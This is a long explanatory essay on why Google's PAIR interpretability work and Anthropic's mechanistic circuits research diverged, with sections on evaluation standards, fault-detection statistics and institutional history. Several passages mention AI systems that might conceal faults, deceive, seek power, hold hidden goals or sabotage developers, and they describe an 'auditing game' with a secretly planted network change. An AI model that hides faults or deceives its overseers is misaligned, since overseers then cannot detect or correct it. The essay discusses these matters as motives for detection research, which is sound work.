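|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Parts of the network that the method rates as important have large effects when someone changes them |
| Completeness | The parts found account for most of the behaviour |
| Stability | The finding survives a new random start, different settings and a reworded prompt |
| Causal validity | The parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour and have little effect on others |
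| Human interpretability | People predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it |

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions of some kind correctly, and a researcher believes that a certain circuit is responsible. If accuracy falls to 30% without the circuit, its necessity is

$$1 - \frac{0.30}{0.90} \approx 0.67$$

If the circuit alone gets 72% right with the rest of the network disabled, its sufficiency is

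$$\frac{0.72}{0.90} = 0.8$$

Barez and colleagues also recommend removing a random set of parts of the same size, since damage to any large part of a network may hurt accuracy. Removing induction heads from small models tested whether those heads were necessary. Such tests can mislead if another circuit takes over when the first is removed, because accuracy may barely fall even though the first circuit normally performs the task.

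This is a much higher standard than a plausible explanation of a few neurons. It is still a proposal, which Barez and colleagues call a starting point. Running all the tests on a large model may cost too much. The last requirement also brings the two research programmes closer, because it resembles the tests with people that Doshi-Velez and Kim called for in 2017.

However, the protocol begins with the researcher choosing a behaviour to explain. The five measures show how well a method explains that behaviour and whether the explanation is useful to people. None of them measures whether the method would have helped anyone find a harmful behaviour they had not thought of, and finding such behaviours was Olah's reason for reading networks.

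### What would count as reliable detection

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposed a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models for testing explanations, but warned that results from such tests might not carry over to real use. The experiment with planted concepts described earlier would be one such test. It would need many more faults, and some teams working without explanations, to show that an approach reliably finds unsuspected faults.

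Every team could query the model. Some teams would have only that access, while others would also have the training data, TCAV or circuit tools, or both the data and the tools. The comparison with teams that only query the model is essential because Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools, such as activation verbalisers, gave automated agents that investigate models no clear gains over agents that only study behaviour.

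The number of faults tested matters because a few successes are weak evidence. A method that finds only 74% of faults has about a one-in-twenty chance of finding ten out of ten. To be 95% confident that a method finds at least 95% of faults of a certain kind, researchers would have to see it find 59 in a row. The three successful teams at Anthropic all examined the same model, so their results are evidence about only one fault.

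False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose one model in a hundred has a hidden fault, and a method flags 95% of faulty models but also 5% of sound ones. Then only about 16% of the models it flags would be faulty. A developer could accept this if checking a flagged model took little work, but a company would be unlikely to withdraw a product on such evidence.

Strong evidence for an explanation tool would therefore be that teams using it find nearly all of several dozen varied faults, clearly more than teams without it, and rarely report faults in a sound model. People who did not build the tool should choose the faults. Some faults should come from models that failed in real use, because a fault that researchers plant through special training may leave clearer traces than one that arises by accident.

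## Why the two research programmes diverged

In 2021 and 2022 nobody had this kind of evidence for any explanation tool, so test results can't be why researchers at Google and Anthropic worked so differently. The causes must be their different goals and workplaces. There is less evidence about these causes, because few of the researchers have written about why they chose one kind of research over another.

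### Shared beginnings at Google Brain

Chris Olah started out at Google Brain, where Kim developed TCAV. According to 80,000 Hours, he had left university without a degree and was studying machine learning on his own when he got an internship there. At Google Brain, he helped create DeepDream, which alters a picture to exaggerate whatever a network detects in it.

Kim and her co-authors built on this work. In the TCAV paper, they thanked Olah and two others for the DeepDream code, which they used to visualise what their concept vectors represented. Olah was also one of the Google engineers who found that their computer-generated images of dumbbells included an arm. Kim and her co-authors later confirmed this finding with TCAV.

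Google Brain also took part in early research on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) examined accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was then at Google Brain, as were his co-authors Olah and Dan Mané. The other three co-authors worked at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

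"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used an office-cleaning robot as its main example. If the robot gets a reward whenever it sees no mess, it might cover the mess with something it can't see through. It might also knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but can't list everything else in the office that the robot might damage. A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim gave much the same reason for explaining models, which was that designers can't write down everything they want.

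Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He presented this kind of research as part of responsible stewardship of a new technology, and described the problems as minor at the time but important for future systems. Google was therefore willing to associate itself publicly with research on the safety of advanced AI a year before it launched PAIR.

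| Date | Where Olah worked | What he and his colleagues published |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Google Brain | DeepDream |
| June 2016 | Google Brain | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| March 2020 | OpenAI | The first article in a series on circuits in image classifiers |
| December 2021 | Anthropic | The first paper on transformer circuits |
| March 2022 | Anthropic | The report on induction heads |

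### Where the word "mechanistic" came from

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Wiegreffe (2024) dates its first use to March 2020, when Olah and his team at OpenAI began the circuits series in the online journal Distill. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that Olah has confirmed more than once that he wanted a new name to set the study of circuits apart from saliency maps.

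At the time, interpretability research mostly focused on saliency maps because machine learning research mostly focused on image classification. Saphra counted citations at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020 and found that more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main conferences on language.

Researchers had also begun to doubt saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite papers on this, including "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", which Kim co-wrote. Kim and Olah therefore both wanted to move away from the method. Kim replaced pixels as the unit of explanation with concepts that people choose, while Olah used the network's own neurons and connections.

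The term has since acquired several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four, and TCAV counts as mechanistic under some of them.

| Sense of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Does it include TCAV? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output | Partly, since TCAV measures the effect of a direction on the class score but doesn't trace how the network computes either |
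| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

### Two communities with similar methods

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language model research, the divide was more between communities than between methods. Academic researchers had been looking for linguistic structure inside language networks since about 2016 by training probes, studying attention and trying to label individual neurons. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, devoted to this work, in 2018, and the main computational linguistics conference added a separate interpretability track in 2020.

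Olah's circuits research had been new in computer vision, but when it expanded to language in 2021, other researchers in that field already had similar goals and methods. The work on induction heads went further than earlier studies of attention by explaining how pairs of heads work together, but Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the language research as a direct continuation of existing academic work.

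Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, often because they had been persuaded that language models might threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many academics didn't know that this community was growing.

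When the two groups met, the academics complained that the newcomers ignored their work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of research on its subject. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The groups were also hard to separate by method. In his guide to the field, Neel Nanda classed activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic. He classed ROME as non-mechanistic, although the work on ROME uses activation patching to find the layers to edit.

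The overlap in methods is the convincing part of this argument. The claim that the divide was cultural is partly true by definition, because Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers into communities by their lead authors' backgrounds and professional networks, and sorting that way always produces a social divide.

Their history also concerns academic language research rather than Google in particular, though some of Google's work fits it well. They cite Tenney's 2019 study of BERT's layers and the BERT illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, and Tenney's website lists a 2022 paper co-written with Saphra. LIT and the image search for pathologists fit less well, because PAIR built them for people who wanted to use a model for a practical task. Changing a pronoun to see whether the answer changes is also quite different from multiplying out weight matrices. At Google, then, the difference in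 method followed from a difference in purpose and audience.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?*, describe the two communities as "united by the same goal: AI safety". The main text of *Mechanistic?* does not go that far, and attributes social responsibility, curiosity and a wish for better tools to both groups. It describes many mechanistic researchers as concerned about catastrophic risk, but does not say this of the other group.

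### The harm each group wanted to prevent

The explanation best supported by participants' own statements is that the two programmes were concerned with different kinds of harm. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security, but considered accidents a separate class of problem. They expected accidents to become more dangerous as systems gained autonomy. A system that only makes recommendations usually has limited power to do harm, while one that controls an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct.

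This distinction partly explains the difference in methods. The network that grades eye disease makes a recommendation and a doctor decides, so it makes sense to give the doctor an explanation in her own terms. If a system acts without anyone reviewing each step, there may be no one to explain it to. Someone has to find the faults before the system runs, and asking it questions isn't enough if it might conceal them.

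Olah's team at OpenAI was already practising this kind of inspection in 2019. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger wrote after long discussions with Olah, describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to find the change with interpretability tools, without seeing any of the network's errors. PAIR was testing its tools with pathologists in the same year, and each group had chosen a test that suited the harm it worried about.

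In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders decided to make interpretability central to the company's direction, and he gives deception and power-seeking by AI systems as major reasons for the research. He wrote this several years later, as the head of a company that benefits from a reputation for safety, and he admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influenced his account. But the 2016 paper and Olah's 2021 call for proposals show that both men held these concerns before there was much of a reputation to protect.

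However, people could do this research without fearing advanced AI. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah credited many of his ideas to a loose community around Distill, and added that not everyone in it would agree with him about safety. He also had a motive besides safety. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared the models to an alien organism that could do remarkable things and that everyone would be desperate to understand. Wattenberg had similarly described interpretability to Harvard as a basic scientific problem. The AlphaZero studies likewise examined a network mainly to find out what it had learned about chess.

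Anthropic's concern about harm from AI is a better explanation of why it spent scarce money and staff on reverse-engineering models in its first year than of why any individual enjoyed the work.

### How much anyone could hope to understand

Worry about advanced AI can't fully explain the divergence, because many people who shared that worry did not try to reverse-engineer networks. According to Hubinger, Olah thought one of the biggest differences between him and many others in AI safety was his belief that very strong interpretability was possible. He hoped to translate a network into readable code that would match what it did, though the code might be as long as the Linux operating-system kernel.

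Olah based this optimism on finding that the concepts in InceptionV1 were clearer than those in AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer as models improved, until the models reached roughly human ability. After that, he thought, their concepts would become precise but alien. Two image classifiers are weak evidence for a claim about all future systems, and the neurons in language models later proved harder to name than he had hoped.

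Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, said in the same discussion that a readable version of a network should be able to replace the original without any loss of accuracy, and that the team was not interested in "interpretable approximations". TCAV gives one number for one concept, so it is useful only to someone who will accept much less than this. Kim had openly accepted less when she compared using a model to using a chainsaw.

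Other safety researchers thought Olah was asking for too much. In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan wrote that the team had got its results by inspecting weights and neurons by hand, and that he did not expect this to scale. The mechanistic programme needed people who believed both that the danger was serious and that neural networks could be understood, and several of them helped found Anthropic.

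### Google's products and their users

PAIR's work reflected its place inside a company with very many products. According to Dixon and Terry, by 2023 the group had helped build MakerSuite, which let people without programming experience try out ideas with a language model in minutes instead of months. It had also developed a way to make filters for toxic language from as few as 80 examples. The Data Cards Playbook, a set of activities for documenting datasets, drew on the experience of more than 20 teams at Google.

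Anthropic had no comparable users when it published its first circuits papers, because it did not release Claude to the public until 2023. Its interpretability researchers had no customers asking why a model had turned down a loan or misread a scan, so they could spend months studying a two-layer model with no practical use.

Demand inside Google for tools probably influenced what PAIR built, although Dixon and Terry don't say this. But Google also funded research with no obvious commercial purpose, such as DeepDream and the study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge.

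A company concerned about catastrophe can also explain its models to customers. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations highly. He mentions mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to be able to explain. This is very close to the reason Google's researchers gave for their own work. Products and users probably influenced the order of each organisation's work more than they determined what it could do.

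### Designers, scientists and the models they studied

The people involved did not divide neatly into designers who made pictures for users and scientists who took networks apart. PAIR's founders came from data visualisation, but Olah was also known for his visualisations. He founded Distill partly because interpretability research often needs interactive diagrams, which ordinary journals could not print. Wattenberg and Viégas contributed an early Distill article on how to read the maps that a popular method produces from high-dimensional data. Tenney, who co-led the work on LIT, had been a physicist studying very fast molecular processes.

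Professional training may have affected which readers each researcher had in mind. Designers learn to watch other people use what they make, and PAIR did a lot of this. But training does not seem to have determined who was willing to study a network's internals, since Wattenberg did so both before and after he left Google.

The models that mattered at the time, classifiers for Google's researchers in 2017 and language models that generate text for Anthropic's in 2021, explain even less of the divergence. Olah developed the circuits approach on an image classifier, although Amodei calls the decision to focus on language models crucial. PAIR moved to generative models at about the same time as Anthropic. LIT handled a model that writes summaries in 2020, and the study of AI Chains followed in 2021. When they studied large language models, PAIR's researchers asked how people could control them,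 while Anthropic's asked how attention heads copy text.

The change from classifiers to models that generate text may have had a less direct effect. A classifier for eye disease can only return a grade, even when it is badly wrong, whereas a model that can write anything, including computer code, gives people more reason to wonder what else it might do. This would have made Olah's concerns seem more pressing, but only to people who already shared them.

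### The people who left

By 2019 Olah was leading OpenAI's Clarity team, and Amodei had also moved to OpenAI. Both then left to help found Anthropic. Google therefore lost two of the three Brain researchers behind *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, including Olah, who had done most to develop the study of circuits.

These departures are a good explanation of where the mechanistic programme grew. Small research fields depend heavily on a few people, and Olah took his methods, his interests and some of his collaborators with him. If he had stayed, Google Brain might well have published the first papers on transformer circuits.

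Staff departures are a poor explanation of PAIR's agenda. Olah was still at Google Brain when PAIR began in July 2017 and when Kim and colleagues circulated the TCAV paper later that year. Both kinds of research were done in the same laboratory, and their researchers exchanged code. Google's parent company also had researchers working on the safety of advanced AI at DeepMind throughout the period.

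### Journals, forums and grants

Olah thought this kind of research was scarce partly because of how academics earn credit. Machine-learning departments hired and promoted people for conference papers, and conferences mostly rewarded new benchmark records, which careful study of an existing network did not produce. Hubinger describes Distill as Olah's answer, an "adapter" that would turn such studies into publications that universities recognised.

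Distill published research from both programmes for a while, but it stopped publishing in the summer of 2021, a few months before Anthropic's first circuits paper. Anthropic put its papers on its own website. Google's researchers published mostly at conferences, and PAIR's work on Data Cards and prototyping appeared at those on fairness and the design of computer systems, so a student could now easily have read one literature and not the other.

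Funding widened the gap between the two programmes. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected with effective altruism have spent millions on grants for mechanistic interpretability. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it gives high priority to the risks of advanced AI. From 2021 a training programme called MATS brought in people from outside machine learning. Olah's call for proposals in 2021 was for one of these funders. Researchers inside Google and Anthropic drew salaries and didn't need the grants, but the money influenced what new researchers worked on and what they called it.

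Most of this came too late to have started the divergence, since PAIR was four years old and the circuits series more than a year old when the training programme began. The forums and funders better explain why the groups stayed apart after 2021 and why the mechanistic one grew so quickly.

### Fairness and the dispute over Google's Ethical AI team

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. The second of the seven objectives was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. The third was that AI should be "built and tested for safety", and its explanation referred to best practice in AI safety research. The Principles therefore officially supported both kinds of concern. They also came too late to explain PAIR or TCAV, since Kim and colleagues had already tested image classifiers for associations with gender and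 race in 2017.

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while she said Google had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell. The dispute damaged Google's standing with fairness researchers as Anthropic was getting started.

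The dispute could have pushed PAIR in either direction. Google had a stronger reason to show that it took bias seriously, which would favour more work on fairness. Its researchers also had a reason to be careful about publishing criticism of language models, which might have discouraged studies of how those models could do harm. Dixon and Terry don't mention the dispute, and PAIR's main methods predate it, so any effect on the group's choice of research is a guess.

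The emphasis on fairness probably helped sustain PAIR's agenda, because it gave the group an important problem to work on with the models Google already had. But people who cared about fairness did not have to be opponents of those who cared about catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues had supported both concerns in 2016, and Olah later used biased neurons in CLIP as practice for finding worse things.

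### What PAIR's researchers have said

Amodei and Olah have explained why they took up the safety agenda. The people at PAIR have explained their own agenda but not why they did not pursue safety-motivated work. Dixon and Terry list what the group works on, Tenney's website gives the questions that interest him, and Kim's slides on TCAV state her goals for interpretability. None of these accounts describes a decision against research on severe harm from advanced AI. A first-hand explanation, if one exists, would be better evidence than any of the inferences here.

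PAIR may never have decided to diverge from safety-motivated work. It had been building tools and gaining users for four years when the first paper on transformer circuits appeared, and a group in that position would not normally need a reason to continue.

Kim came closest to explaining the divergence when, in 2025, she and her co-authors left the search for hidden goals to methods that inspect a network's internals. That amounts to a division of labour, and it doesn't suggest that she ever thought the safety agenda was mistaken.

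### Researchers and methods that crossed over

Researchers moved between the two programmes quite easily after 2022, which suggests that neither their training nor their choice of method had caused the split. At Harvard, Wattenberg and Viégas worked with Kenneth Li and others on a small language model that learned the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). They trained it to predict the next legal move from lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

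Li and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations and could read off the contents of each square. When they changed the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. They used a mechanistic style of experiment to investigate a scientific question, namely whether a model trained on sequences learns anything about the world that produced them.

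"Emergent World Representations" (2022) needed non-linear probes to recover the board state from a model trained on Othello moves. In 2023 Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe also works if it looks for "my piece" and "your piece" instead of black and white, because the model represents the board from the point of view of the player about to move. Wattenberg, a co-founder of PAIR, was by then publishing with Nanda, one of the best-known safety-motivated researchers in the field.

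Wattenberg has stayed close to that community. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations. In his essay, Amodei thanks Wattenberg and Tom McGrath, who had led the first study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge, for comments on a draft.

PAIR's own methods moved in the same direction. Dixon and Adam Pearce, who had worked on the BERT illusion, helped develop *Patchscopes* (2024). This method takes an activation from one run of a language model and inserts it into another, whose prompt is designed to make the model put the activation into words. For example, the second prompt might list words that are each repeated, such as "cat" followed by "cat", and end with a blank that the inserted activation fills. If the model then writes "Paris", the activation probably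 represented Paris.

*Patchscopes* combines PAIR's interest in explanations that people can read with direct intervention on a network's internals. Barez and colleagues devote a section to it in their survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. They also observe that scattered research communities have increasingly come together under the "mechanistic" label, a change that Saphra, one of their co-authors, had hoped for in 2024.

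### PAIR and the safety researchers at Google DeepMind

By 2025 PAIR belonged to Google DeepMind, which also had a mechanistic interpretability team led by Nanda. The two groups now had the same employer, models and products, which is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the institutional causes of the divergence. If working for different companies had been the main cause, their aims should have begun to converge.

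Tenney's website shows some signs of this divergence. He lists "intrinsic analysis" of a model's representations among his group's interests, and he wants to know what knowledge a model's parameters store and how the model reasons with it. Both questions would also fit Anthropic's research. But he also asks how people can build their own mental models of when AI works, and the page doesn't mention deception or severe harm. His recent projects include a tool for comparing the outputs of two models and a method for tracing a model's facts back to its training data. This is one researcher's website, so it can't show what everyone at PAIR thought.

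Nanda's team changed more, and in an unexpected direction. In 2025 it deprioritised sparse autoencoders after simple probes beat them at detecting harmful requests. Late that year the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead pick problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method first and measure its progress on practical tasks. Barez and colleagues now list "pragmatic interpretability" as one of six orientations in the field.

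Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. In 2017, Kim and her colleagues had built TCAV on the same kind of classifier, and Doshi-Velez and Kim had argued for testing explanations on real tasks. Nanda's team had arrived at much of what Google's earlier researchers recommended, though its tasks did not usually involve doctors or other outside users.

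The safety team had evidently given up the ambition to read a whole network but kept its reason for trying. In the same interview, Nanda said he wanted to use interpretability to find out whether people should be concerned about a model, and he spoke of gaining confidence that a system isn't sabotaging its developers. The belief that networks are fully readable helps explain what Anthropic did in 2021, but by 2025 it no longer reliably distinguished safety researchers from others.

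Concern about severe harm has been a more lasting cause of the divergence than the others. It was present in 2016, before PAIR existed, and it still distinguished the work of Nanda's team from Tenney's work, as he described it, when both groups had the same employer and many of the same methods. The departures from Google and the founding of Anthropic explain why people with this concern had the staff and computers to act on it in 2021. This explanation is hard to test because it depends on so few people, and the comparison inside Google DeepMind is only about two years old.
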